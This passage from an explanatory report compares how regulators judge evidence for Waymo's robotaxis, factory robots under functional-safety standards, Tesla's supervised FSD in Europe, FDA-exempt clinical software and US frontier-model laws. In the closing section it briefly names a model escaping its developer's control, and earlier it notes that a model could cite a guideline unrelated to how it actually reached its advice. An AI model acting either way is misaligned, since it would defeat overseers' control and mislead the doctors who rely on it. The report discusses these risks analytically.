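None of this shows that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. The company said that the November construction incident involved no collision or injury, and its human benchmarks exclude freeways. California acted on a repeated error that could have killed a road worker, without waiting for crash statistics. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other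 hazards, and has not said when it will decide.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The rules have two versions because some countries approve each type of vehicle before sale and others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. They must also write a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that their simulators are credible. After release, they must monitor the vehicles, record safety data and report problems. The vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

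Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on these procedures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That should reduce the bias against broad systems. In the earlier taxi example, the all-weather car had to pass a separate zero-failure test in each of ten conditions. With a safety case, its developer could argue that some evidence from heavy rain also applies to snow, and could use simulation where real trips are scarce. Monitoring after release also delays some of the cost of evidence until the car is earning money.

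A bias towards designs with readable stages could remain, or even grow. The developer of such a system can divide the safety case into smaller claims and test each one, such as the claim that the car detects traffic cones and the claim that it never plans a path through them. The developer of a pure end-to-end system has to rely more on tests of the whole car. An assessor might reasonably find the first safety case more convincing, but might also be swayed by a neat explanation that adds little assurance.

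The rules may also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of audits and monitoring over many vehicles. A flexible standard also leaves applicants less sure of what will satisfy the assessor. Similar uncertainty seems to have slowed the first medical devices of a new type in Stern's study. The UN group has drafted guidance to reduce this uncertainty, and individual countries can bring back firmer requirements. China's representative said that its national regulation would build on the UN text with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It is too early to know which designs will win approval. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning and not as final validation of the technology.

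### The cost of waiting

Some people want a higher bar than "competent human driver." Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people for their use to expand. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many lives might be lost because of such a demand. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across many simulated futures with different rates of adoption and improvement.

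The early start saved more lives in nearly every scenario over the first 15 years. Over the longer term it saved more in all of them, and in many the difference was more than half a million American lives. This is partly because cars already in use can supply experience that makes later versions safer. The result could change if early crashes turned the public against the technology and slowed its adoption.

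According to Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles on city streets than the human benchmark. If a requirement delayed 100 million miles of this driving, and people made the same journeys in ordinary cars, roughly 20 more cars would be involved in serious crashes. This estimate does not apply to freeways, where no such comparison exists. Restricting driverless cars there can still put people back in cars with human drivers, as some passengers reported when they switched to services such as Uber during the first freeway suspension.

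The 10% policy would also be hard to apply. Kalra and Groves could assume that a car was 10% safer, but a regulator would have to verify it, and Kalra and Paddock had earlier found that small improvements take far more driving to demonstrate than large ones. A regulator that insists on statistical proof before release may therefore end up waiting for a nearly perfect car, even if the law requires only a slightly better one.

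## Why do factories keep learning systems inside simple, verified limits?

Factories often let one system do the work and give a second, much simpler system the power to stop it. Engineers then need strong evidence only about the simple system, whereas the developer of a driverless car has to show that the whole car drives safely. The two-system design is older than modern AI, and it allows a factory to use a robot with a learned controller even though nobody can prove that the controller will never make a dangerous mistake.

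### Safety functions and their failure rates

ISA (2024), a professional society for automation engineers, illustrates the idea with a pressurised vessel in a process plant. Sensors measure the pressure, and a programmable safety controller closes a shutdown valve if the pressure exceeds a limit. Closing the valve is a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there when a particular danger arises. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that tries to make such functions work when people need them.

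The main international standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers estimate how much risk a function has to remove and assign it a level. Each level is ten times as demanding as the one below.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures in frequent or constant use | Testing time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours | 34 years |
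| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours | 34,000 years |

The chance of failing when needed applies to functions that a plant uses at most once a year, such as the shutdown valve. The hourly rates apply to functions in regular use, such as keeping a robot away from people. The testing times use the same arithmetic as the driverless taxi example, with 95% confidence and the most lenient hourly rate at each level.

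Since nobody tests a machine for 340 years, engineers calculate the failure rate of its hardware from records of how often each part breaks. Software doesn't wear out, so its dangerous faults come from mistakes people made when they specified or wrote it. Under IEC 61508, developers guard against these mistakes by writing down what the software must do, building it with approved methods and checking each stage against the written requirements.

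A neural network fits this process badly because its developers supply examples instead of a complete specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that training can give too much weight to common situations and too little to rare, critical ones. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who heads a company that makes humanoid robots, similarly distinguishes being clever on average from being safe in the worst case.

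### What the standards allow

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. This is weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. The entry covers AI that corrects faults, a very different use from a neural network that recognises people. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German commission on workplace safety standards, concluded in 2022 that IEC 61508 had no usable guidance on AI.

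TR 5469, published in 2024, filled part of the gap. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can check Class I against existing safety standards. Class II requires extra methods as well, and no adequate methods exist for Class III. Many deep learning models fall into Class II or III.

TR 5469 also distinguishes between the places where a developer might use AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
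|---|---|
| A | Runs as part of the safety-related system |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Stays outside and cannot affect the safety function |

TR 5469 offers no adequate way to use Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety standards to any class of technology, and the AI may keep learning during use. A developer can therefore let an opaque network run a machine if the network cannot interfere with the system that protects people.

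TR 5469 is guidance. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. TS 22440 is still in preparation, and the comment period on a committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

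A third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication. The IEC registered the final draft of its software part on 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. The draft in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers Class I software, and also Class II software if the developer meets the additional requirements of TS 22440.

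### How a simple system can control a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In one of his examples, engineers have two programs for sorting a list, a slow one they can prove correct and a fast one they can't. They run the fast program first and give its output to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program needs only one quick pass. If the fast program made a mistake, the slow program corrects it, and the sorting just takes longer.

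A machine needs a stricter arrangement, because a bad action can hurt someone before anything corrects it:

1. Engineers build a simple backup controller and calculate the conditions from which it can always bring the machine to safety.
2. During use, the complex controller proposes an action.
3. A monitor calculates whether the machine would still be within those conditions after the action. If so, the action goes ahead.
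4. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The monitor has to act early, because a truck travelling at full speed one metre from a wall can no longer brake in time to avoid a crash.

The complex controller can be a neural network because the safety argument depends on the monitor, the backup controller, the sensors and the calculation of what the machine can do, rather than on how the complex controller works. UpDoc's fixed dosing program and Waymo's validation layer follow the same general idea.

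A poor controller can still make the whole machine more dangerous. Suppose a shutdown valve fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the process controller lets the pressure get too high once in ten years, accidents would happen about once in 1,000 years on average. With the same valve, a controller that does so every year would raise that to once in 100 years. TR 5469 assigns usage level C to AI that changes how often a plant needs its safety system.

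### What the limits cost

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it behaves like the limiter, leaving no reason to use it. Engineers can set wider limits by calculating how the machine will move, but these calculations also assume the worst case and tend to be conservative.

NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for robots, says some autonomous forklifts crawl or stop inside truck trailers because their safety sensors mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles. Suppose a forklift takes 0.2 seconds to react, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and must always be able to stop within the distance to the nearest object. It could travel at about 1.2 metres per second with 1 metre of clear space, but at only about 0.3 metres per second with a wall 10 centimetres to its side, even if it were driving parallel to the wall.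 A more skilful learned driver could go no faster, because the limit doesn't depend on skill.

NVIDIA's proposed solution uses cameras mounted around the loading area. When AI software detects that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is nearby, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's own safety sensors. If a worker enters, or if steam or poor light makes the camera images unreliable, the system switches the sensors back on. A small program with fixed rules, running on an isolated part of the computer, makes the final decision.

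TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, has inspected this safety concept, but NVIDIA gives no results from a working warehouse. The forklift would drive faster because it would no longer treat every wall as a possible person. But its safety would depend partly on whether a neural network detects a worker, so the developer would need much more evidence about the network.

### Robots that share space with people

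For many years, factories kept most robots behind fences. ISO 10218:2025, the main safety standard for industrial robots, allows people and robots to share a space if the installation keeps them far enough apart or limits how hard the robot can hit someone. It takes much of its approach from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, which gives formulas for both methods.

The required distance must leave enough time for the robot to stop while a person walks towards it:

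S = 1.6(t + s) + vt + d + a

The assumed walking speed is 1.6 metres per second, t is the robot's reaction time, s is its stopping time, v is its speed, d is its stopping distance, and a is an allowance for measurement errors and for reaching arms. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.4 seconds, needs about 1.25 metres of separation before the allowance. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same brakes, it needs only 0.3 metres. A robot that works close to people therefore has to move slowly.

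If contact is possible, the robot must also stay below limits on force and pressure. The 2016 specification sets a limit of 140 newtons for squeezing a person's chest and twice that for a brief impact. The corresponding speed is

v = F/√(μk),

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of that part of the body, and μ combines the masses of the robot and the body part. Using the specification's values for the chest, a robot with an effective moving mass of 30 kilograms could travel at about 0.43 metres per second. One with an effective mass of 5 kilograms could travel at 0.84. This gives manufacturers a reason to build lighter robots, and a lighter robot really is less dangerous. The limits may change, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a project to revise the contact thresholds.

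Neither formula depends on how the robot chose its movement. An assessor can measure the robot's speed, stopping distance and force without understanding its planning software. Distance limits require a reliable way to detect people. A conventional laser scanner treats anything in its protected zone as a possible person. The scanner is simple to verify, but it will stop the robot for a stray cardboard box.

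### What if cutting the power is dangerous?

Brakes can hold an ordinary robot arm still when it loses power, but a two-legged robot falls over, perhaps onto the person it should have protected, so its backup controller has to do something harder than switch it off.

Existing standards did not cover this danger. When ISO proposed a new one, companies were already using balancing robots. Its proposal said that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in workplaces where public access is barred or restricted. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable,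 according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is likely around mid-2028 if the committee stays on schedule.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system of its humanoid robot, Digit. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. A later version carried a safety controller on board, which could step in when the main control system made a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that this controller is rated at performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

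Digit's emergency stop also changed, and the motors now keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Unlike a robot arm, Digit needs a controller to keep it balanced during the stop. If that controller is learned, it becomes part of the safety function.

Even with these features, Agility Robotics kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers. A barrier is easy to verify and works whatever the robot's software does, but it takes up space and keeps the robot from many jobs. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with 10-by-20 plexiglass walls.

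By September 2026, Digit robots were at nine customer sites and had worked more than 65,000 hours in total. Even with no dangerous failures, that record would rule out only rates above about 46 dangerous failures per million hours. Performance level d requires a rate below one per million hours, so field experience cannot yet replace engineering evidence about the safety controller.

In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot uses cameras and AI to detect people, and it can move aside, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when someone comes around a corner. Kneeling makes the robot low and stable, so it has less far to fall if it loses power.

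Digit 5 gives AI a much larger role in safety, because failing to detect a person could now cause an injury. NVIDIA's laboratory is inspecting the system before Agility Robotics seeks final certification from an independent company. NVIDIA also supplies the computer that runs the detection software, so the independent company's judgement will be more informative than the laboratory's.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

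When Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, European law will treat learning systems differently depending on whether they perform a safety function. Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machinery themselves, but the regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Machines with such systems built in also need an outside assessment, but the assessor has to examine only those systems.

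A self-evolving system needs this assessment if it decides whether a person is in a robot's way, but a learned controller that chooses how a robot arm picks up a box does not need it if a separate, conventional system protects people. The regulation also prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A system that continues to learn after sale clearly fits, but it is less clear whether a network trained in advance and then given fixed weights does. If such networks fall outside the category, manufacturers will have a reason to stop their systems from learning during use. Stopping this learning would also make the systems easier to test, since their behaviour would not drift from that of the version engineers examined. Agility Robotics plans to expand in Europe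 in early 2027, so Digit 5's detection software could be an early test of how assessors read the rule.

### Do the limits keep learned control out?

Industry already uses learned controllers. According to NVIDIA, the controller that coordinates Digit's whole-body movements learned by reinforcement learning over millions of simulated episodes. Engineers then ran it in a second simulator to find errors caused by the first one's physics. In 2023, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company ENEOS Materials announced that a reinforcement-learning controller would stay in regular use on a distillation column after a 35-day trial.

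Safety requirements have mostly affected which decisions learned control makes in factories and where the machines can work, rather than keeping it out altogether. Agility Robotics says it started from the guidelines and workflows of industrial sites and worked backwards to a safe design. That is strong evidence of redesign, though the company has an interest in presenting safety as its advantage. The barriers around earlier versions of its Digit robot are evidence of a real drawback, because they kept the robot from tasks it might have done well.

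It is harder to say how much of this the formal standards caused. Agility Robotics notes that ISO standards are voluntary, and credits some of its early lessons to the strict requirements of customers such as Amazon. Even without a standard, a factory owner would have good reasons to separate an unpredictable machine from workers. No one has compared injuries and output at similar sites with and without these limits, so the barriers' effects on both are uncertain.

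The arrangement also works only for dangers that a simple device can measure, such as pressure, speed, force and distance. Recognising a person among boxes is too complicated for a short list of rules, so developers are now trying to certify neural networks for that job. Other dangers are even harder to measure. For example, a robot could hand a worker the wrong chemical while staying within every limit on speed, force and distance.

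## Does keeping a human in charge let a system through on less evidence?

For dangers that no simple device can measure, such as a wrong diagnosis or a misread junction, the usual safeguard is a person who can overrule the system. Unlike a shutdown valve, that person has no certified failure rate. Regulators often ask for less proof about a system when a person supervises it, which gives developers an incentive to relabel a capable system as an assistant.

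### How supervision changes the arithmetic

In the earlier taxi example, a developer needed about 3 million trips without a failure to meet a limit of one serious failure per million. Suppose a driver sits at the wheel and catches nine in ten of the car's serious mistakes. The car can then make one serious mistake per 100,000 trips, and the developer needs only about 300,000 trips to show that. If the driver catches only half, the developer needs about 1.5 million.

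How many of a car's mistakes drivers catch is hard to measure. A car that makes one serious mistake per 100,000 trips would take 10 million trips to make a hundred. That is more driving than would be needed to prove the car safe without a driver. Researchers can stage mistakes on a test track instead, but drivers who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention than usual.

Drivers may also catch fewer mistakes as the car improves. If a car makes a serious mistake once per 1,000 trips and its driver catches 99% of them, accidents happen once per 100,000 trips. If the developer then makes the car ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80%, accidents happen once per 50,000 trips, twice as often as before.

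### When medical software counts as advice

US law has treated some supervised medical software differently since 2016, when Congress exempted it from regulation as a medical device. The law firm Covington lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
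3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first condition helps explain why radiology dominates the FDA's list of AI devices. A program that reads scans cannot use the exemption, however closely a radiologist supervises it, whereas one that gives advice based on written records may be exempt and so never appear on the list.

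On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption. The 2022 version had required software to offer a list of options, even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should judge what is "clinically appropriate". Cooley, another law firm, says in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA also became more tolerant of risk scores.

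| FDA may leave it alone | FDA still regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Suggests a specific approved drug, based on symptoms and medical history | Gives advice that needs an immediate response, for example within 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |
| Estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event from test results and lifestyle | Predicts how a patient will respond to a treatment |

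The time limit follows from the fourth condition, because a doctor who has to act at once may not have time to check the software's reasoning. The exemption also excludes software that advises patients directly, so UpDoc could not have used it for its insulin instructions.

### A real basis or a plausible one?

The fourth condition seems to favor systems whose reasoning can be understood, but a developer might satisfy it with an explanation that has little to do with how the system works. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines. A language model could produce its advice in some other way and then cite a guideline that supports it. The guidance does not discuss AI, so it does not settle whether the explanation must match the model's actual reasoning.

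That may not matter when the doctor can check the advice against the guideline. But suppose the model misses a patient's kidney disease and recommends a drug that is safe for most people but dangerous for this patient. The guideline is real and the explanation is clear, but the explanation doesn't mention the kidney disease, so the doctor has to notice the omission without help.

Making a model truly readable may also not be enough for it to qualify. Doctors can read and edit the later pneumonia model, but its curves come from patient records, and Covington notes that the FDA has not addressed tools that rely on new data sources or proprietary algorithms. A program that repeats a published guideline might qualify more easily, even if it is less accurate.

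The exemption also depends on doctors actually checking the software's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much, and a fluent explanation could make it worse. The FDA cites this bias as a concern, but Cooley criticises the agency for relying on a single article from a 2004 aeronautics journal. None of the four conditions requires a company to measure how often doctors catch bad advice. By contrast, software that helps radiologists find disease on scans may need a study of how well doctors perform with it.

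### What Tesla asked Europe to approve

Carmakers make a similar choice when they label their systems. The engineering body SAE divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver can do something else until the car signals the driver to take over.

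Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can change lanes, turn at junctions and follow a route through a city. *Article 39*, Tesla's summary of its evidence for European regulators, classifies FSD as Level 2. It cites the SAE standard, which bases the level on how the maker intends to divide responsibility between driver and car, regardless of what the car can technically do. The same software could therefore be classified at a different level if Tesla told drivers they could stop watching.

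Level 2 may simply be an accurate description of Tesla's car, which still needs a driver, so this does not mean that Tesla disguised a Level 3 system. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* cites the agency's earlier finding that Tesla was nowhere near releasing self-driving technology at scale.

Even as a Level 2 system, FSD conflicted with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Tesla argued that its neural network chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation and is therefore incompatible with deterministic, rule-based regulation. Waymo criticises end-to-end systems like this one partly because they are hard to validate, but Tesla used the same property as grounds for an exemption. EU law lets a national authority provisionally approve technology that conflicts with existing rules if it is at least as safe. Tesla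 asked for five exemptions:

1. On highways, FSD could start manoeuvres itself and stop asking drivers to hold the wheel, as long as a camera could monitor them.
2. It could do the same on other roads.
3. It could start a manoeuvre even if it had detected that the driver was inattentive.
4. It could corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. It could sometimes exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

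The third request is hard to reconcile with the Level 2 label, since the safety of a Level 2 car depends on an attentive driver. Tesla defended the request with data from 513 million lane changes made in North America over two months. Only 2.5% of them came within seven seconds of an attention warning, though that is still about 13 million lane changes.

### Tesla's statistics

Tesla compared crashes in cars using FSD with crashes in Teslas that people drove themselves, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The figures below cover North America from January to October 2025 and count crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint.

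| Major crashes per million miles | FSD | Driven by hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Main roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Busy town streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

Tesla counted a crash against FSD if the system had been on at any point in the previous five seconds, so the crash still counted if the driver took over at the last moment. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not account for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that the results show associations but do not prove cause.

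These gaps could matter because drivers choose when to use FSD. Suppose crashes are four times as common in bad weather, and people do 20% of their manual driving in bad weather but only 5% of their FSD driving. FSD would have 28% fewer crashes per mile even if it drove no better than they did. This could explain a good part of the differences in Tesla's table, though not all of them.

The figures also measure the car and driver together. If a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the table counts that trip as crash-free for FSD. Tesla says this is the right way to judge a supervised system, which is reasonable, but the figures don't measure how safely the car would drive alone.

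Evidence from Europe was much more limited. Tesla's test drivers covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. At the average North American rate for Teslas that people drive themselves, that distance would produce only about 0.4 major crashes, so a clean record was likely even if FSD was no safer than those drivers.

Tesla used weaker comparisons elsewhere. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes slides for Swedish officials claiming that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Tesla had compared its rate of crashes that set off airbags with a national rate that included much milder crashes, and its cars with an average vehicle that was much older. Ten of the eleven independent researchers Reuters consulted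 called the figures misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026). The application compares Teslas with other Teslas, which largely avoids those two errors.

### The Dutch tests

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 for use in the Netherlands. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work, including over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's marketing figures. It also checked how Tesla had collected its data and compared test cars using FSD in Europe with recent Teslas without it.

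So Tesla still faced a long assessment despite the Level 2 label, but the label affected what RDW had to conclude. RDW found that FSD was at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, and gave its strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. The UN rules for driverless vehicles instead require a car, with no one supervising it, to drive at least as well as a competent human.

RDW also made Tesla report monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 cars with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At Tesla's North American rate for FSD, about three major crashes would have happened over that distance. Dutch roads may be safer, or RDW may be using "relevant" narrowly. RDW does not define the word in its explanation.

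Outsiders cannot easily check the rest of the evidence. Reuters obtained emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to keep its documents confidential, and RDW declined to release details of its tests, citing trade secrets. In April RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it claimed only that FSD was at least as safe, and Reuters found that RDW had published no data to support either statement.

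### Objections and the EU vote

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argues that better assistance makes drivers worse supervisors, because they have less to do and their attention drifts. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also points to two US federal investigations into FSD, one into whether it detects when its cameras cannot see properly and the other into traffic violations such as running red lights. ETSC's letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), cites research that found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond that of features already mandatory in the EU, such as automatic emergency braking.

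Some officials shared these worries. A Swedish investigator was surprised that Tesla allowed FSD to speed, and a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads, according to emails quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Estonia's decision is the clearest evidence that supervision can make up for doubts about a system. An Estonian official had concerns about speeding but told Just Auto that the country had approved FSD because drivers remain responsible. Denmark's road authority also stressed that drivers are fully responsible for obeying speed limits. Legal responsibility gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but it does not make the car less likely to speed.

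Other governments obtained changes to the system through the approval process. Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Tesla cut this to 10%. It tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving, which makes the driver's role clearer. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres per hour, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

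EU countries may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, which had opposed an earlier version, now says it will vote in favour. Jakobi reports that the Commission still wants technical changes before approval, and that if the vote fails, existing national approvals will expire after six months.

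### Have carmakers given up on Level 3?

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both withdrawn Level 3 systems and now offer supervised ones. BMW's Level 3 option cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Its supervised Level 2 replacement costs €1,450 and allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 kilometres per hour. BMW can use the Level 2 system's certification in 60 countries.

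Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system had similar limits in the United States. It worked only in California and Nevada, on certain highways, at up to 40 miles per hour, in daylight and good weather. The company's new supervised system is designed for busy city traffic as well as highways.

The companies attributed these withdrawals only partly to evidence requirements. BMW said that too few customers bought its system for it to be profitable, according to BMWBlog. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the value to customers and the difficulty of certifying Level 3 state by state. Level 3 cars also need backup steering, braking and power, which cost money regardless of what evidence regulators require.

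Regulation may still have reduced demand indirectly. InsideEVs says that rules limited what the Mercedes-Benz system could do, and few people will pay thousands of euros for a feature that works mainly in traffic jams. Nobody has separated the effect of these limits from that of hardware costs. Mercedes-Benz is still developing a Level 3 version for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour.

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have done much the same as a self-driving taxi developer that sells its all-weather car as an aid to a human driver. Their customers get help on more roads and at higher speeds, but have to keep watching the road.

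### How good a safeguard is the driver?

Supervision can be a safeguard. A driver may notice a problem that the car's cameras have missed, and the car may react to something the driver has not seen. Tesla's crash figures are at least consistent with this. Tesla also reports that its cabin cameras detected a third as many signs of fatigue per highway mile when drivers used FSD. In tests with its own European drivers, 92% made a relevant check, such as looking in a mirror, before FSD moved into the right lane, compared with 81% when they changed lanes themselves. But those drivers were trained to supervise FSD, and ordinary owners may be less careful after months of uneventful trips.

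A federal investigation found that in many crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, drivers had their hands on the wheel as required but did nothing to avoid the crash (Fortune, 2022). In crashes with available video, investigators estimated that drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car can easily detect hands on the wheel, but this is a poor measure of attention. In March 2026, US investigators also concluded that drivers' overreliance on assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system.

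Cameras that track a driver's eyes measure attention more directly, but drivers can trick them. NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). Some owners fooled the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves. One said he slept while the system drove because the taboo had faded as the system improved.

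Forty-three videos are not enough to estimate how common this is among the many people who use FSD. Tesla's attention data cannot provide a reliable estimate either, because a driver who fools the camera is recorded as attentive. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has also questioned Tesla about encouraging drowsy drivers to switch FSD on. FSD might make those drivers safer if they would have kept driving anyway, but it might put them in more danger if they would otherwise have stopped to rest.

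ETSC asked RDW how much hands-free driving slows drivers' reactions, and how it had assessed the risk that people would rely on FSD too much after weeks or months. Answers to those questions would be better evidence about supervision than the videos or the warnings. Regulators accept supervision in cars, where drivers may have only seconds to react, but the FDA does not exempt software whose advice doctors must act on within 24 hours. However, software that qualifies for the exemption skips FDA review altogether, while Tesla still had to go through RDW's tests.

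Another argument for supervision is that it lets developers gather evidence while a person limits the harm. Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, far more than Waymo's cars have ever driven without a human driver. Developers can study when drivers took over and simulate what the car would have done otherwise. But even extensive supervised driving can leave important faults undetected, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones showed.

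## What must a general-purpose AI model show before release?

A driver-assistance system performs one task, so RDW could test how safely Tesla's performed it. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can write software, answer medical questions or draft contracts, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Lawmakers have mostly asked only whether such a model could contribute to a catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois have laws on this, but none requires a company to prove that its model is safe before releasing it.

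### What the laws require

The three state laws have largely the same scope. They apply to frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model might give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

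California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require the model to achieve any particular result. A company could publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day, unless its own framework ruled that out. If it published nothing, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, but SB 53 itself provides no way to stop the release.

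New York came closer to restricting which models companies could release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Even that version would not have required the state's approval before deployment. Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

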